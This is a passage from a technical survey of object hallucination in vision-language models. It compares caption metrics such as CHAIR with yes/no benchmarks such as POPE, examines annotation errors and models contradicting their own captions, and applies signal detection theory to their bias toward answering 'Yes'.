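| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 16.5 | 84.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 26.7 | 72.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 28.5 | 74.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 19.8 | 81.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6 | 19.6 | 78.5 |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 95.6 | 32.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 33.3 | 64.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 90.6 | 18.9 |

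Models that invent fewer objects in their captions also tend to give fewer false "Yes" answers. The rank correlation calculated from these scores is 0.80, or 0.83 with F1 in place of the false-alarm rate. Both successors in the table, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, do better than their predecessors on both tasks, whereas in THRONE the successors' captions got slightly worse on COCO.

Differences between the studies could explain why AMBER gives a correlation of 0.8 and THRONE 0.2. THRONE's F0.5 penalises a caption for leaving objects out, while AMBER's CHAIR ignores omissions. AMBER also includes GPT-4V, a much stronger commercial model that came first on both tasks. Without it the correlation falls to about 0.7, and without the three best captioners (GPT-4V, Qwen-VL and CogVLM) it falls to 0.6. Chance may also account for much of the gap. With nine models, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from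 about 0.3 to 0.95, which overlaps widely with THRONE's interval. A moderate positive correlation between the two abilities would fit both studies.

Such a link could exist simply because better models are better at most things. Comparing versions of a single model removes some of that general improvement, and there Wang and colleagues found the tasks moving in opposite directions:

- Moving from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter language model raised MiniGPT-4's yes/no F1 from 64.7% to 66.7%, but its CHAIR also rose, from 13.6% to 14.3%.
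- The same change in LLaVA-1.5 lowered CHAIR from 7.8% to 7.0% and lowered F1 from 74.7% to 73.1%.
- In its last stage of training, on conversational instructions, MiniGPT-v2's CHAIR fell from 35.0% to 32.8% and its F1 fell from 16.6% to 10.8%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the MiniGPT-v2 result to training data. They think the academic datasets used in the previous stage, which had short, structured answers, helped with questions, and that the instructions then helped with free-form text. This is similar to the explanation that LLaVA-1.5 gives reliable short answers because it was trained on short-answer prompts. But the changes are small, and some depend on the measure. Hal, the share of captions with any error, improved for the larger MiniGPT-4 and worsened for MiniGPT-v2, while CHAIR changed in the opposite direction for each. The larger LLaVA-1.5 also had slightly higher accuracy on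 the questions despite its lower F1.

AMBER's overall score is the average of F1 and (100% − CHAIR), which hides the difference between the tasks. CogVLM (83.4) and LLaVA-1.5 (83.5) score almost the same, although CogVLM is better at captions and LLaVA-1.5 is better at the questions.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still test their methods on models from 2023. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, for example, use LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP. But a few papers on reducing hallucination include newer models and report how they do on both tasks before any treatment. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, ran AMBER on Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, alongside two of the older models:

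| Model | F1, yes/no questions | CHAIR in captions | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.8 | 3.7 | 50.5 | 19.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.4 | 4.6 | 53.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.9 | 4.5 | 55.8 | 20.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL answers questions about objects much better than LLaVA-1.5, but a slightly larger share of the objects in its captions are not in the image. Its captions also mention more of what is there, so they are not clearly worse.

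On COCO, Qwen2.5-VL's captions contain fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5's, with a CHAIR-I of 9.6% against 15.6%. However, its caption F1, which also counts omissions, is lower, at 70.8% against 80.7%. If that F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that are mentioned, Qwen2.5-VL mentioned about 58% of the annotated objects and LLaVA-1.5 about 77%. Some of the improvement in CHAIR therefore probably comes from naming fewer COCO objects.

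In *SAVAA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AMBER on two 2025 models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and on the older LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Without mitigation, the three models had yes/no F1 scores of about 89% to 92%, higher than any model in the original AMBER study. Their CHAIR scores were about 7.5% to 7.8%, close to what Wang and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5, and between 49% and 62% of their captions mentioned at least one absent object. Taken at face value, two years of progress greatly improved yes/no answers but barely changed the rate of invented objects in captions.

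The comparison is shaky, though, because caption scores vary a lot between studies. Wang and colleagues reported a CHAIR of 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5, while Jeong and colleagues reported 3.7% on the same benchmark. InstructBLIP's score was also nearly half as high in the second study, at 4.6% compared with 8.8%. The yes/no scores hardly differed, at 74.7% and 74.8% for LLaVA-1.5. Cover barely changed either, which suggests that shorter captions don't explain the lower CHAIR scores. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a CHAIR of 6.8% and a Hal of 32.8% for a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. That Hal is well below the lowest that Zhang and colleagues found for their three models.

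Results can be safely compared only within one study. That leaves the result for Qwen2.5-VL, which gives clearly better answers but writes captions that are better on some measures and worse on others. None of these 2026 papers tests that year's leading commercial models on both captioning and question answering.

### Mistakes by judges and annotators

Benchmark scores also include errors that the models did not make. To estimate how often THRONE and CHAIR misread captions, Kaul and colleagues had a person check 165 captions, 15 from each model. THRONE and CHAIR disagreed on ten of each 15 and agreed on the other five. When they agreed, 2.5% of the judgments were wrong. When they disagreed, the error rate was 8.0% for THRONE and 23.3% for CHAIR. Disagreements occur in about 30% of all captions, so the overall error rates are about 4% for THRONE and 9% for CHAIR, which the paper reports as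 precisions of 96% and 91%.

Most of CHAIR's errors are of the "customers" kind, which matters for research on contradictions. When asked, the model correctly said there was no person at the fruit stall, but CHAIR wrongly counts the caption as saying there was one. It therefore records a caption-only hallucination, a contradiction the model never made. THRONE's errors come mostly from definitions. COCO's "tv" category includes computer monitors, but a language model given a caption that mentions a monitor does not infer that there is a TV.

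In a separate check of 90 captions, 69 of the 71 false objects were inventions and two were real objects mistaken for similar ones, such as a squash racket called a tennis racket. False objects in captions therefore seldom come from mislabelling something real.

For yes/no questions, look-alikes are a bigger problem, partly because COCO's annotators confused them too. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) found POPE questions based on a plate labelled as a bowl and a monitor labelled as a TV. They created POPE-R by correcting such labels and removing cases that people could not decide, such as whether a table with a bag and no food on it is a dining table. Such corrections are hard to get right. The monitor's original label, for example, was correct under COCO's definition of "tv".

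Lin and colleagues also found that models sometimes answer "Yes" for reasons other than misperception. One model answered "Yes" when asked about an orange because a frisbee was orange. Another picture showed a girl playing a Wii game, and the question was about a TV. No TV was visible, but she was presumably looking at one, so Lin and colleagues argue that "Yes" should count as a reasonable inference. But if the question is whether the object is *in the image*, the correct answer is still "No".

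In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all of POPE's questions by consensus between two people. Of the objects POPE labels as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. For instance, POPE had labelled scooters as motorcycles, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the labels for absent objects, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most of those errors involved things that are easy to overlook, such as people in the background.

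When 17 open models were rescored on the corrected labels, without the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by F1, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B appeared to miss 98 of 1,500 present objects. On the corrected labels it missed 12, so most of its apparent misses had been on questions with a wrong or doubtful label. On the random version of POPE, correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false "Yes" answers for most models, because the original labels had counted some wrong answers as correct, such as agreeing that a scooter was a motorcycle.

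Models with nearly the same F1 score can differ in how often they say an absent object is present. On POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-26B has an F1 score of 90.1% and Ovis2-8B has 90.0%, but InternVL2.5-26B answers "Yes" to 14.4% of the questions about absent objects and Ovis2-8B to only 5.1%. Correcting the labels barely changes these two error rates.

Wrong labels and misread captions affect a test for contradictions differently. If a caption mentions a laptop and the model then denies that there is one, the two replies conflict whatever the photograph shows, so a wrong label can only change which reply counts as the error. A judge that misreads the caption, however, can report a conflict where there is none.

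### From averages to single objects

Even with perfect labels and judges, a correlation between rankings wouldn't show how often one model contradicts itself, because it doesn't show whether the model's two sets of errors concern the same objects. Two rankings can match perfectly even if every error is a contradiction, and they can be exactly reversed with hardly any contradictions. For example, three models could mention 10, 11 and 12 out of 100 absent objects in their captions and answer "Yes" about 12, 11 and 10 of the same 100, respectively. If each model's two sets of errors overlap as much as possible, no model has more than two contradictions.

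Error rates do set a minimum for the number of question-only hallucinations, like the traffic light. For every 100 objects present in the COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 made about 29 false claims in its captions and gave about 60 false "Yes" answers. Even if it also affirmed every invented caption object when asked, at least about 31 false answers concerned objects its captions did not claim. The number of caption-only hallucinations, like the clock, could be anywhere from 0 to 29.

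## Questioning a model about the objects in its own captions

A same-object test measures how often a model denies the objects it invented in its own captions. Researchers have the model describe an image, extract the objects it mentions and ask it whether each one is present. In published results, InstructBLIP never denied an object it had mentioned, while LLaVA-1.5 denied about one in ten of the objects it had mentioned and more than a third of those it had invented.

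### A precedent in text-only models

Language models without vision also contradict themselves. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*). The paper calls the first prompt a generator query and the second a validator query. *Generator-validator consistency* is the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

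Counting how often a model approves its own answers would give 100% to a model that approves everything, so Li, Shrivastava and colleagues add randomness to their consistency test. In some tasks, they randomly ask the generator for either a correct answer (*r* = 1) or a deliberately wrong one (*r* = −1). The validator's verdict *v* is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False", and a case counts as consistent only if *v* = *r*. In other tasks, the validator chooses between two options in random order. Either way, a model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50%.

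GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 79.1%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, in 59.9%. Consistency depended heavily on the task, with GPT-4 scoring 95.3% on trivia questions but 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation. Some failures may come from the generator, because a model that cannot produce a wrong answer on request also counts as inconsistent.

Same-object tests on VLMs usually lack this safeguard. Every question is about an object the model has mentioned, so the consistent answer is always "Yes". The original LLaVA, which answered "Yes" to more than 95% of POPE's questions, would look almost perfectly consistent. A randomised version could name one object from the caption and one that the caption leaves out, then ask which is in the image.

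### Near-perfect agreement in short captions

In 2023, Li and colleagues, who devised POPE, tested whether models' answers to its questions reflect what the models perceive. They compared each model's captions with its answers about the same objects, in both directions. They chose InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 because neither answered "Yes" to nearly everything.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
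| Objects that got a "No" | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Of these, mentioned in captions | 0 | 5 |
| Objects mentioned in captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of these, got a "Yes" | 664 | 961 |

They took this as strong support for POPE. MiniGPT-4's figures don't quite agree, since 73 of the objects it mentioned did not get a "Yes", but only five of the objects that got a "No" were in its captions. The two counts probably cover different questions. For example, one may be limited to the six objects that POPE asks about in each image.

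The zero for InstructBLIP is weak evidence that its captions and answers are related. In the same paper, about 2.5% of the objects in its captions were absent from the photographs, which would be about 17 of the 664. If each of POPE's 500 photographs lacks about 75 of COCO's 80 categories, there are some 37,500 absent objects, so one picked at random had about a 1 in 2,200 chance of appearing in a caption. InstructBLIP correctly denied roughly 1,200 absent objects, so fewer than one of those should have appeared in a caption even if its captions and answers were unrelated.

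The real objects that InstructBLIP wrongly denied are more informative. Its recall on POPE suggests there were about 90 of them. By chance, 20 to 30 should have appeared in its captions, but none did. The model missed these objects both when captioning and when asked, perhaps because they were small or partly hidden.

A model's agreement with its own captions also doesn't mean the captions are accurate. If about 17 of the 664 mentioned objects were inventions, InstructBLIP confirmed all of those inventions. MiniGPT-4's results don't show whether it confirmed or denied its inventions. At the 6.7% error rate of its short captions, about 69 of its 1,034 mentioned objects would be absent from the images, and it failed to confirm 73. Those 73 could include all of the inventions or none of them.

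InstructBLIP's captions were only about eight words long and mentioned 1.3 objects per photograph, so its later answers had few claims to contradict. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Allison Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of the objects in InstructBLIP's long captions of 5,000 COCO photographs were absent according to CHAIR. That is about ten times the rate in the short captions, though counting only the first mention of each object may raise the share somewhat.

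### Three tests of LLaVA-1.5

The tests on LLaVA-1.5 used long descriptions, so there were more invented objects to ask about. The tests differ in which objects they cover and in how they determine whether an object is in the image.

| | Objects asked about | Checked against | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | All objects mentioned in 500 captions | Three object detectors | About 10% of answers were "No" |
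| Han and colleagues | A sample of the claims in captions | Human judgment | "No" was right 94% of the time, "Yes" 97% |
| Chen and colleagues | Only the absent objects in 500 captions | CHAIR | CHAIR-I fell from 14.3% to 9.3% after deleting the denied objects |

Sun and colleagues used a text-only language model to list the objects in each caption, then asked LLaVA-1.5 about every one, with the instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". Their list could include things outside COCO's 80 categories, such as a fireplace. This also meant that they could not rely on COCO's annotations to find out which answers were right. Instead they ran three object detectors, each of which gives a confidence that the object is in the image, and combined the confidences into one probability:

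$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.73 + 2.67\,Y + 1.61\,G + 2.27\,T$$

Here *Y*, *G* and *T* are the confidences of the detectors YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP. An object that none of them detects gets a probability of about 15%, and one that all three detect with full confidence gets 99%.

The objects that LLaVA-1.5 denied tended to have lower probabilities than the ones it confirmed, so its denials were not random. But this doesn't show how many of the denied objects were real. Detectors miss things too, especially small objects, which a VLM is also likely to overlook.

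Han and colleagues turned claims from captions into short questions and checked the answers to 100 of them per model by hand. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant on the floor, then correctly denied both. Answers about attributes and relations were much less reliable than answers about whether objects were present. On attributes such as colour and number, "No" was right 80% of the time and "Yes" 82%. On relations between objects, the figures were 77% and 74%. A newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, gave similar results. The case for trusting short answers over captions therefore applies mostly to whether objects are present.

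Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 only about objects that CHAIR had marked as absent. They deleted an object from the caption whenever the model answered "No", then recomputed both CHAIR scores. CHAIR-S fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, which means that the number of captions containing an absent object fell from 245 to 180 out of 500. They present this drop as evidence of a "latent capacity for self-verification". The remaining errors are just as important, because they are invented objects that the model did not deny when asked.

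### How many inventions the model denied

Chen and colleagues do not report the share of inventions that LLaVA-1.5 denied, but their CHAIR-I scores imply it. Out of every 100 objects mentioned, 14.3 were absent. If the model denied *k* of these, deleting them removes *k* from both the absent objects and the total:

$$\frac{14.3 - k}{100 - k} = 0.093$$

This gives *k* = 5.5, or 39% of the invented objects. If the total stays at 100 when the score is recomputed, *k* is 5.0, or 35%. So LLaVA-1.5 denied between 35% and 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest. A smaller share of the faulty captions, 27% (65 of 245), became clean, because a caption with two invented objects becomes clean only if the model denies both.

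A model can confirm most of the objects it invents and still give mostly correct "Yes" answers, so a high rate of confirmed inventions can be consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that 97% of "Yes" answers about objects were right. This example shows how, using 100 mentioned objects and rounded figures from Chen and colleagues. It assumes that the model confirms every real object.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
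|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Invented objects | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | **95** | **5** | **100** |

Of the 95 "Yes" answers, 86 (91%) are right, even though the model confirmed nine of its 14 inventions. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would be right 86% of the time, because 86 of the 100 captioned objects are real. The share of "Yes" answers that are right is therefore a poor measure of how well a model detects its own inventions.

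The zero in the table is an assumption, because Chen and colleagues did not ask about real objects. Their procedure cannot make a caption's score worse, since every "No" deletes an error. A model that answered "No" to everything would bring both CHAIR scores to zero, and one that answered "No" at random 39% of the time would do about as well as LLaVA-1.5 did. The result shows that the model denied many of the objects it had invented, but not that it could tell them apart from the real objects in its captions.

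LLaVA-1.5 sometimes denies real objects, and on POPE it missed about 9% of them. At that rate, it would deny about eight of the 86 real objects in the example, more than the five invented objects it correctly denied. The true number is probably lower, because objects mentioned in a caption are likely to be easier to see than objects picked from a list of annotations. InstructBLIP missed about 6% of the real objects on POPE but none of the real objects it had mentioned in its captions. Anyone using such answers to correct captions needs to know how many of the real objects in them the model would deny.

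### A higher estimate from the other two tests

Combining results from Sun's and Han's teams gives another estimate of the share of inventions the same model denies. Sun and colleagues found that the model answered "No" for about ten of every 100 objects it mentioned. If 94% of those answers were right, as in Han and colleagues' check, the model correctly denied about 9.4 inventions. If 97% of the other 90 answers were right, it wrongly confirmed about 2.7. The model therefore denied 78% of about 12.1 inventions, twice the share implied by Chen and colleagues' scores.

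One reason to be cautious about the higher figure is that small errors can change it a lot. Han and colleagues used 100 questions about objects, attributes and relations and reported results for "Yes" and "No" separately, so each percentage may rest on only a few dozen answers. If 33 of the questions were about objects and got a "Yes", for example, 97% would mean that 32 answers were right, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to nearly 100%. If the true percentage were 91%, as in the table above, the higher figure would drop from 78% to 54%.

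The lower figure has a different problem, because CHAIR sometimes mislabels objects. If it marks a real cup as absent and the model correctly answers "Yes" when asked about the cup, the model appears to repeat an error. Such mistakes would explain the whole gap only if CHAIR had mislabelled about half of the objects it marked as absent.

The results may also depend on which objects are tested. CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 categories, and Li and colleagues found that models tend to hallucinate the most common of these. A model may be more likely to confirm an absent chair than an absent fireplace. If so, a test limited to COCO objects would find fewer denials than one that covers every object in the caption.

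Chen and colleagues' estimate is the more direct of the two, since it comes from a single experiment and probably covers several hundred invented objects. But mislabelled objects lower it, so the true share is likely somewhat above 39%.

### Do captions and answers go wrong together?

On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to about 20% of the questions about absent objects. If its caption errors and answer errors were unrelated, it should also answer "Yes" to about 20% of questions about objects it invented in its captions, and "No" to the other 80%.

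The model confirmed 61% to 65% of the objects it had invented, according to Chen and colleagues' figures, about three times the expected rate. On these figures, whatever led the model to write "chair" in the caption often also led it to say "Yes" when asked about a chair. That would fit the idea that both replies draw on a shared signal, or that the model misperceived the image. But if the true share of denials is 78%, inventing an object made the model hardly more likely to confirm it. Most caption errors would then come from something that does not affect the answer, as researchers who trust the answer believe.

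Part of the excess may also come from the choice of objects. A model does not invent objects at random, and the ones in its captions may be more likely than the average absent object on POPE to get a "Yes" even if the model had never written a caption. A better comparison would use absent objects that fit the scene equally well but that the caption did not mention.

Either estimate narrows the possible range of contradictions in the COCO photographs that Kaul and colleagues used for THRONE. Applying the two estimates to LLaVA-1.5's 29 false caption claims and 60 false "Yes" answers per 100 present objects gives roughly the following:

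| Per 100 present objects | Model denies 35–39% of its inventions | Model denies 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent hallucinations | 18–19 | 6 |
| Caption-only hallucinations | 10–11 | 23 |
| Question-only hallucinations | 41–42 | 54 |

The figures are rough because the calculation mixes different prompts and different ways of judging captions. But under both estimates, question-only hallucinations are at least twice as common as caption-only ones. Chen and colleagues could not have found any question-only hallucinations, because they asked only about objects in the captions.

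### Agreement on other kinds of question

Researchers have also compared captions with answers to questions that aren't about whether an object is present. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*, cite the work on generator-validator consistency as a precedent for ConBench, a set of 1,000 images with four prompts each. One prompt asks for a caption, and the other three ask about a single fact in true/false, multiple-choice and short free-answer form. The images come from four existing benchmarks, and most are not from common training datasets such as COCO.

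A model's caption can be more accurate than its short answer. In one of their examples, LLaVA correctly described a man wearing a dinosaur costume, but when asked whether a human was playing the dinosaur, it replied, "No, they are dinosaurs". In another, the caption mentions two cats in front of a mirror, but the model chose "One" on a multiple-choice question about the number of real cats. The second cat was presumably a reflection, which would make the short answer correct.

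GPT-4 judges whether each answer agrees with the caption. It receives the caption as a passage and the model's answer as if a student had written it, and says whether the answer is correct according to the passage. In a manual check, 95% of its judgments were accurate. These are the results for some of the 14 models:

| Model | True/false | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
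| Qwen-VL-Max | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| InternVL-v1.2P-40B | 49.8 | 55.5 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.5 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.2 | 36.6 | 39.5 |

The 61% disagreement rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B probably includes answers that don't contradict its captions. The judge can only answer "yes" or "no", so it probably counts an answer about something the caption leaves out as a disagreement. This must happen often, because half of the questions test reasoning or specialist knowledge, in areas such as mathematics, translation and chemistry. A caption of a chemistry diagram, for example, may not include the fact in question. Same-object tests avoid this problem because their questions cover only what the caption states.

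Omissions may also explain part of ConBench's main result, that models with more accurate answers agree more with their own captions. The correlation across the 14 models is above 0.85 for each type of question. But a correct answer agrees with any caption that correctly states the fact, so a model that improves at both tasks automatically becomes more consistent. On true/false questions, commercial models agree with their captions about three points more than expected from their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a bias toward consistency, but more complete captions could also explain it.

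For 11 of the 14 models, agreement with the caption is lowest on true/false questions and highest on short free answers. Accuracy follows the opposite pattern. On questions about simple visual facts, GPT-4o got 89.2% of the true/false questions right, 79.4% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.4% of the free-answer questions. Zhang and colleagues argue that restricting the possible answers moves a model's reply further from what it would say freely. Guessing may also lower agreement on true/false questions, because a model that cannot make out the relevant detail still gets half of them right but is unlikely to have put that detail in its caption.

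Another approach uses rankings instead of yes/no verdicts. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* introduces *CocoCON*, a benchmark that makes small edits to test items so that the correct answer changes in several tasks at once. It then checks whether a model ranks the original and edited versions in the same order in each task. A model that is merely more cautious in one task should still rank them the same way, so a difference in ranking is harder to explain by different thresholds. The models tested were often inconsistent, especially across very different tasks.

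### Newer models

Nobody seems to have asked a model from 2025 or 2026 about every object in its own captions and published how many real and how many invented objects it denies. *ConVBench*, a benchmark from *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), tests consistency by comparing a model's answers to two logically equivalent questions about an image, but it does not involve captions.

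Newer models still appear to invent many objects that they can be asked about. Allison Chen and colleagues found that CHAIR marked 21% of the objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions as absent and 15% of those in the captions of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, compared with 25% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These figures exclude the word "orange", which CHAIR counts as the fruit even when it means the colour.

Removing "orange" does not solve the labelling problem, though. *CLOSE* (2026), a paper on having models verify their own captions, reports a blind check of the 440 objects in 500 Qwen3-VL-8B captions that CHAIR had marked as absent from the images. Simple rules eliminated 127, including 80 uses of "orange" as a colour. Of the other 313, 114 were words used in a different sense, 33 were objects that were in the image, and 67 were borderline or unclear. The remaining 99 were judged absent in at least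 one of two rounds of checking, but only 58 in both.

Repeating Chen and colleagues' test on Qwen3-VL with CHAIR's labels would therefore mostly measure labeling errors. If a caption mentions an orange jacket and the model then says there is no orange in the image, both statements are true, but the test would record that the model invented an orange and then denied it. LLaVA-1.5's captions cause fewer such errors. They average 92 words, compared with 318 for Qwen3-VL, and the same rules excluded only 9 of the 431 objects that CHAIR had marked as absent.

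*CLOSE* also reports that when verification relied only on the model's questions to itself, the number of objects judged absent in both rounds fell from 58 to 2. This suggests that Qwen3-VL can recognise nearly all the objects it actually invented, a much better result than LLaVA-1.5's. But the figures count the objects left in the captions after filtering, not the model's answers to each question, and they depend on how strict the filter is. The filter also removed many real objects, since the number that CHAIR had wrongly marked as absent fell from 33 to 13.

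## Models that describe correctly but answer yes to absent objects

LLaVA-1.5, which left the traffic light out of its caption but said it was there when asked, is a mild case. Of the five models that Li and colleagues first tested with POPE, three (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT) answered "Yes" to between 95% and 100% of the questions, half of which were about absent objects. Their captions were far more selective. When asked for short captions, LLaVA mentioned no absent objects in two-thirds of them. On the easiest version of POPE, it said "Yes" to 91% of the questions about absent objects, so most of its false answers must have concerned things its captions left out.

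POPE's main score hides how extreme this is. Over four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 averaged 67.4%, barely above the 66.7% that a model gets for always answering "Yes". If *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then with equal numbers of present and absent objects

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + F}$$

LLaVA's recall was nearly 100%, which reduces this to 2/(2 + *F*), and with *F* close to 1 the score hardly moves. Working backwards from the four scores gives the share of absent objects that LLaVA correctly denied, assuming full recall each time:

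| Question | F1 | Absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65 | about 9% |
| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58 | about 4% |
| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83 | under 1% |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67 | none |

The wording therefore made a real difference to LLaVA's few correct denials, though F1 changed by only two points.

### Sensitivity and criterion

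Signal detection theory, the source of the two-threshold reading, puts separate numbers on a model's leaning toward "Yes" and its ability to tell present objects from absent ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, sets out the standard version. For POPE, the evidence for present objects forms one bell curve and the evidence for absent objects forms another, lower one that partly overlaps it. The model says "Yes" whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

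$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the hit rate, which is POPE's recall, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1). A $d'$ of zero means the model cannot tell present objects from absent ones, and a negative $c$ means it leans toward "Yes".

Li and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but their figures imply them. Half the questions concern present objects, so the overall share of "Yes" answers is the average of *H* and *F*. InstructBLIP has a recall of 93.9% and a "Yes" share of 55.2% on the random version, which makes its false-alarm rate 2 × 55.2 − 93.9, or about 16.5%. The corresponding *z* values are 1.55 and −0.97, so $d'$ is about 2.5 and $c$ about −0.3. The same calculation for the other models gives:

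| Model | Recall | "Yes" share | False-alarm rate | F1 | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 93.9% | 55.2% | 16.5% | 89.3% | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82.7% | 54.8% | 27.0% | 78.9% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 95.4% | 90.9% | 68.7% | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 99.5% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 68.1% | 1.1 | −2.0 |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 have almost the same sensitivity ($d'$), although MiniGPT-4 scores ten points higher on F1. With a neutral criterion, a model with LLaVA's $d'$ would answer about 78% of the questions correctly, which matches MiniGPT-4's actual score, but LLaVA got 54%. It said "No" only 139 times in 3,000 questions, and 136 of those answers were right, but its "Yes" revealed almost nothing about what it perceived.

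*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the general point that a system can hallucinate because it discriminates poorly or because its criterion is too liberal. LLaVA discriminated less well than InstructBLIP and had a more liberal criterion, but the difference in criterion was much larger.

The criterion $c$ can fall when the questions get harder, even if the model is no more inclined to say "Yes". On POPE's adversarial version, InstructBLIP's recall is slightly lower, at 93.3%, but its false-alarm rate rises to 45%. Its $d'$ falls to 1.6 and its $c$ moves from −0.3 to −0.7. The model accepts present objects no more readily than before, but the absent objects are harder to tell from present ones, which moves the midpoint from which $c$ is measured. A simpler bias measure in *HallusionBench* (2023), the share of "Yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes", has the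 same weakness. For InstructBLIP, it rises from +5 to +19 points.

### How far to trust these estimates

LLaVA's $d'$ depends on three missed objects out of 1,500. Chance variation in that count alone means the true value could be anywhere between about 1.2 and 2.0, so it may be less close to MiniGPT-4's than it appears.

The problem is worse for MultiModal-GPT, which answered "No" only once in 3,000 questions. Its recall is 100%, so the formula for $d'$ gives an infinite result. The usual remedy is to replace each rate *x*/*n* with (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) does for yes/no answers about individual animals. MultiModal-GPT then gets a $d'$ of 0.3, which comes entirely from its single "No". *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when every model's hit rate is at the ceiling, differences in $d'$ reflect only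 the false-alarm rates.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which researchers cannot test with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. This assumption matters most when the threshold is far out in the tail, as LLaVA's is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which studies text-only models, argues for fitting curves of unequal width to measurements at several thresholds. This is easy to do with VLMs, because they compute probabilities for "Yes" and "No" before writing an answer, and researchers can record these and apply any threshold afterwards. For a model like LLaVA, this would show whether "Yes" was less probable for absent objects than for present ones, even if it was always more probable than "No".

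### One model with two leanings

LLaVA-1.5 doesn't share its predecessor's bias toward "Yes", and in some tests it leans toward "No". Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, asked it all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. It gave 3,453 correct "Yes" answers and 257 false ones, a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of under 6%. These figures give a $d'$ of 2.3 and a $c$ of +0.4.

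The POPE scores in the THRONE paper imply quite different rates for the same model, a recall of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. These give a $d'$ of about 2.2 and a $c$ of about −0.2, so the two teams found nearly the same ability to tell present from absent objects, but opposite leanings. Different prompts could explain the opposite leanings. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that, in text-only models, attempts to bias the answers reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where neither condition was near the limit, but reliably moved the sensitivity in only three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and its prompt together.

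If the same holds for VLMs, the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 affirms objects missing from its captions varies with the prompt. A prompt that makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" would produce more cases like the traffic light and fewer like the clock, without changing what the model can distinguish.

Some of the apparent bias toward "No" comes from labeling errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE. A perfect model would answer "No" for the 9.3% of objects labeled present that are actually absent, so its measured recall would be about 91% and it would appear slightly biased toward "No".

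### Contrastive decoding moves the balance

Many proposed remedies for hallucination report gains on POPE, and a shifted criterion can produce such gains by itself. The best-studied example is contrastive decoding. In its visual form (VCD), the model processes the question twice, once with the image and once with a noisy copy. The method then combines the two sets of logits, the scores that a network gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities:

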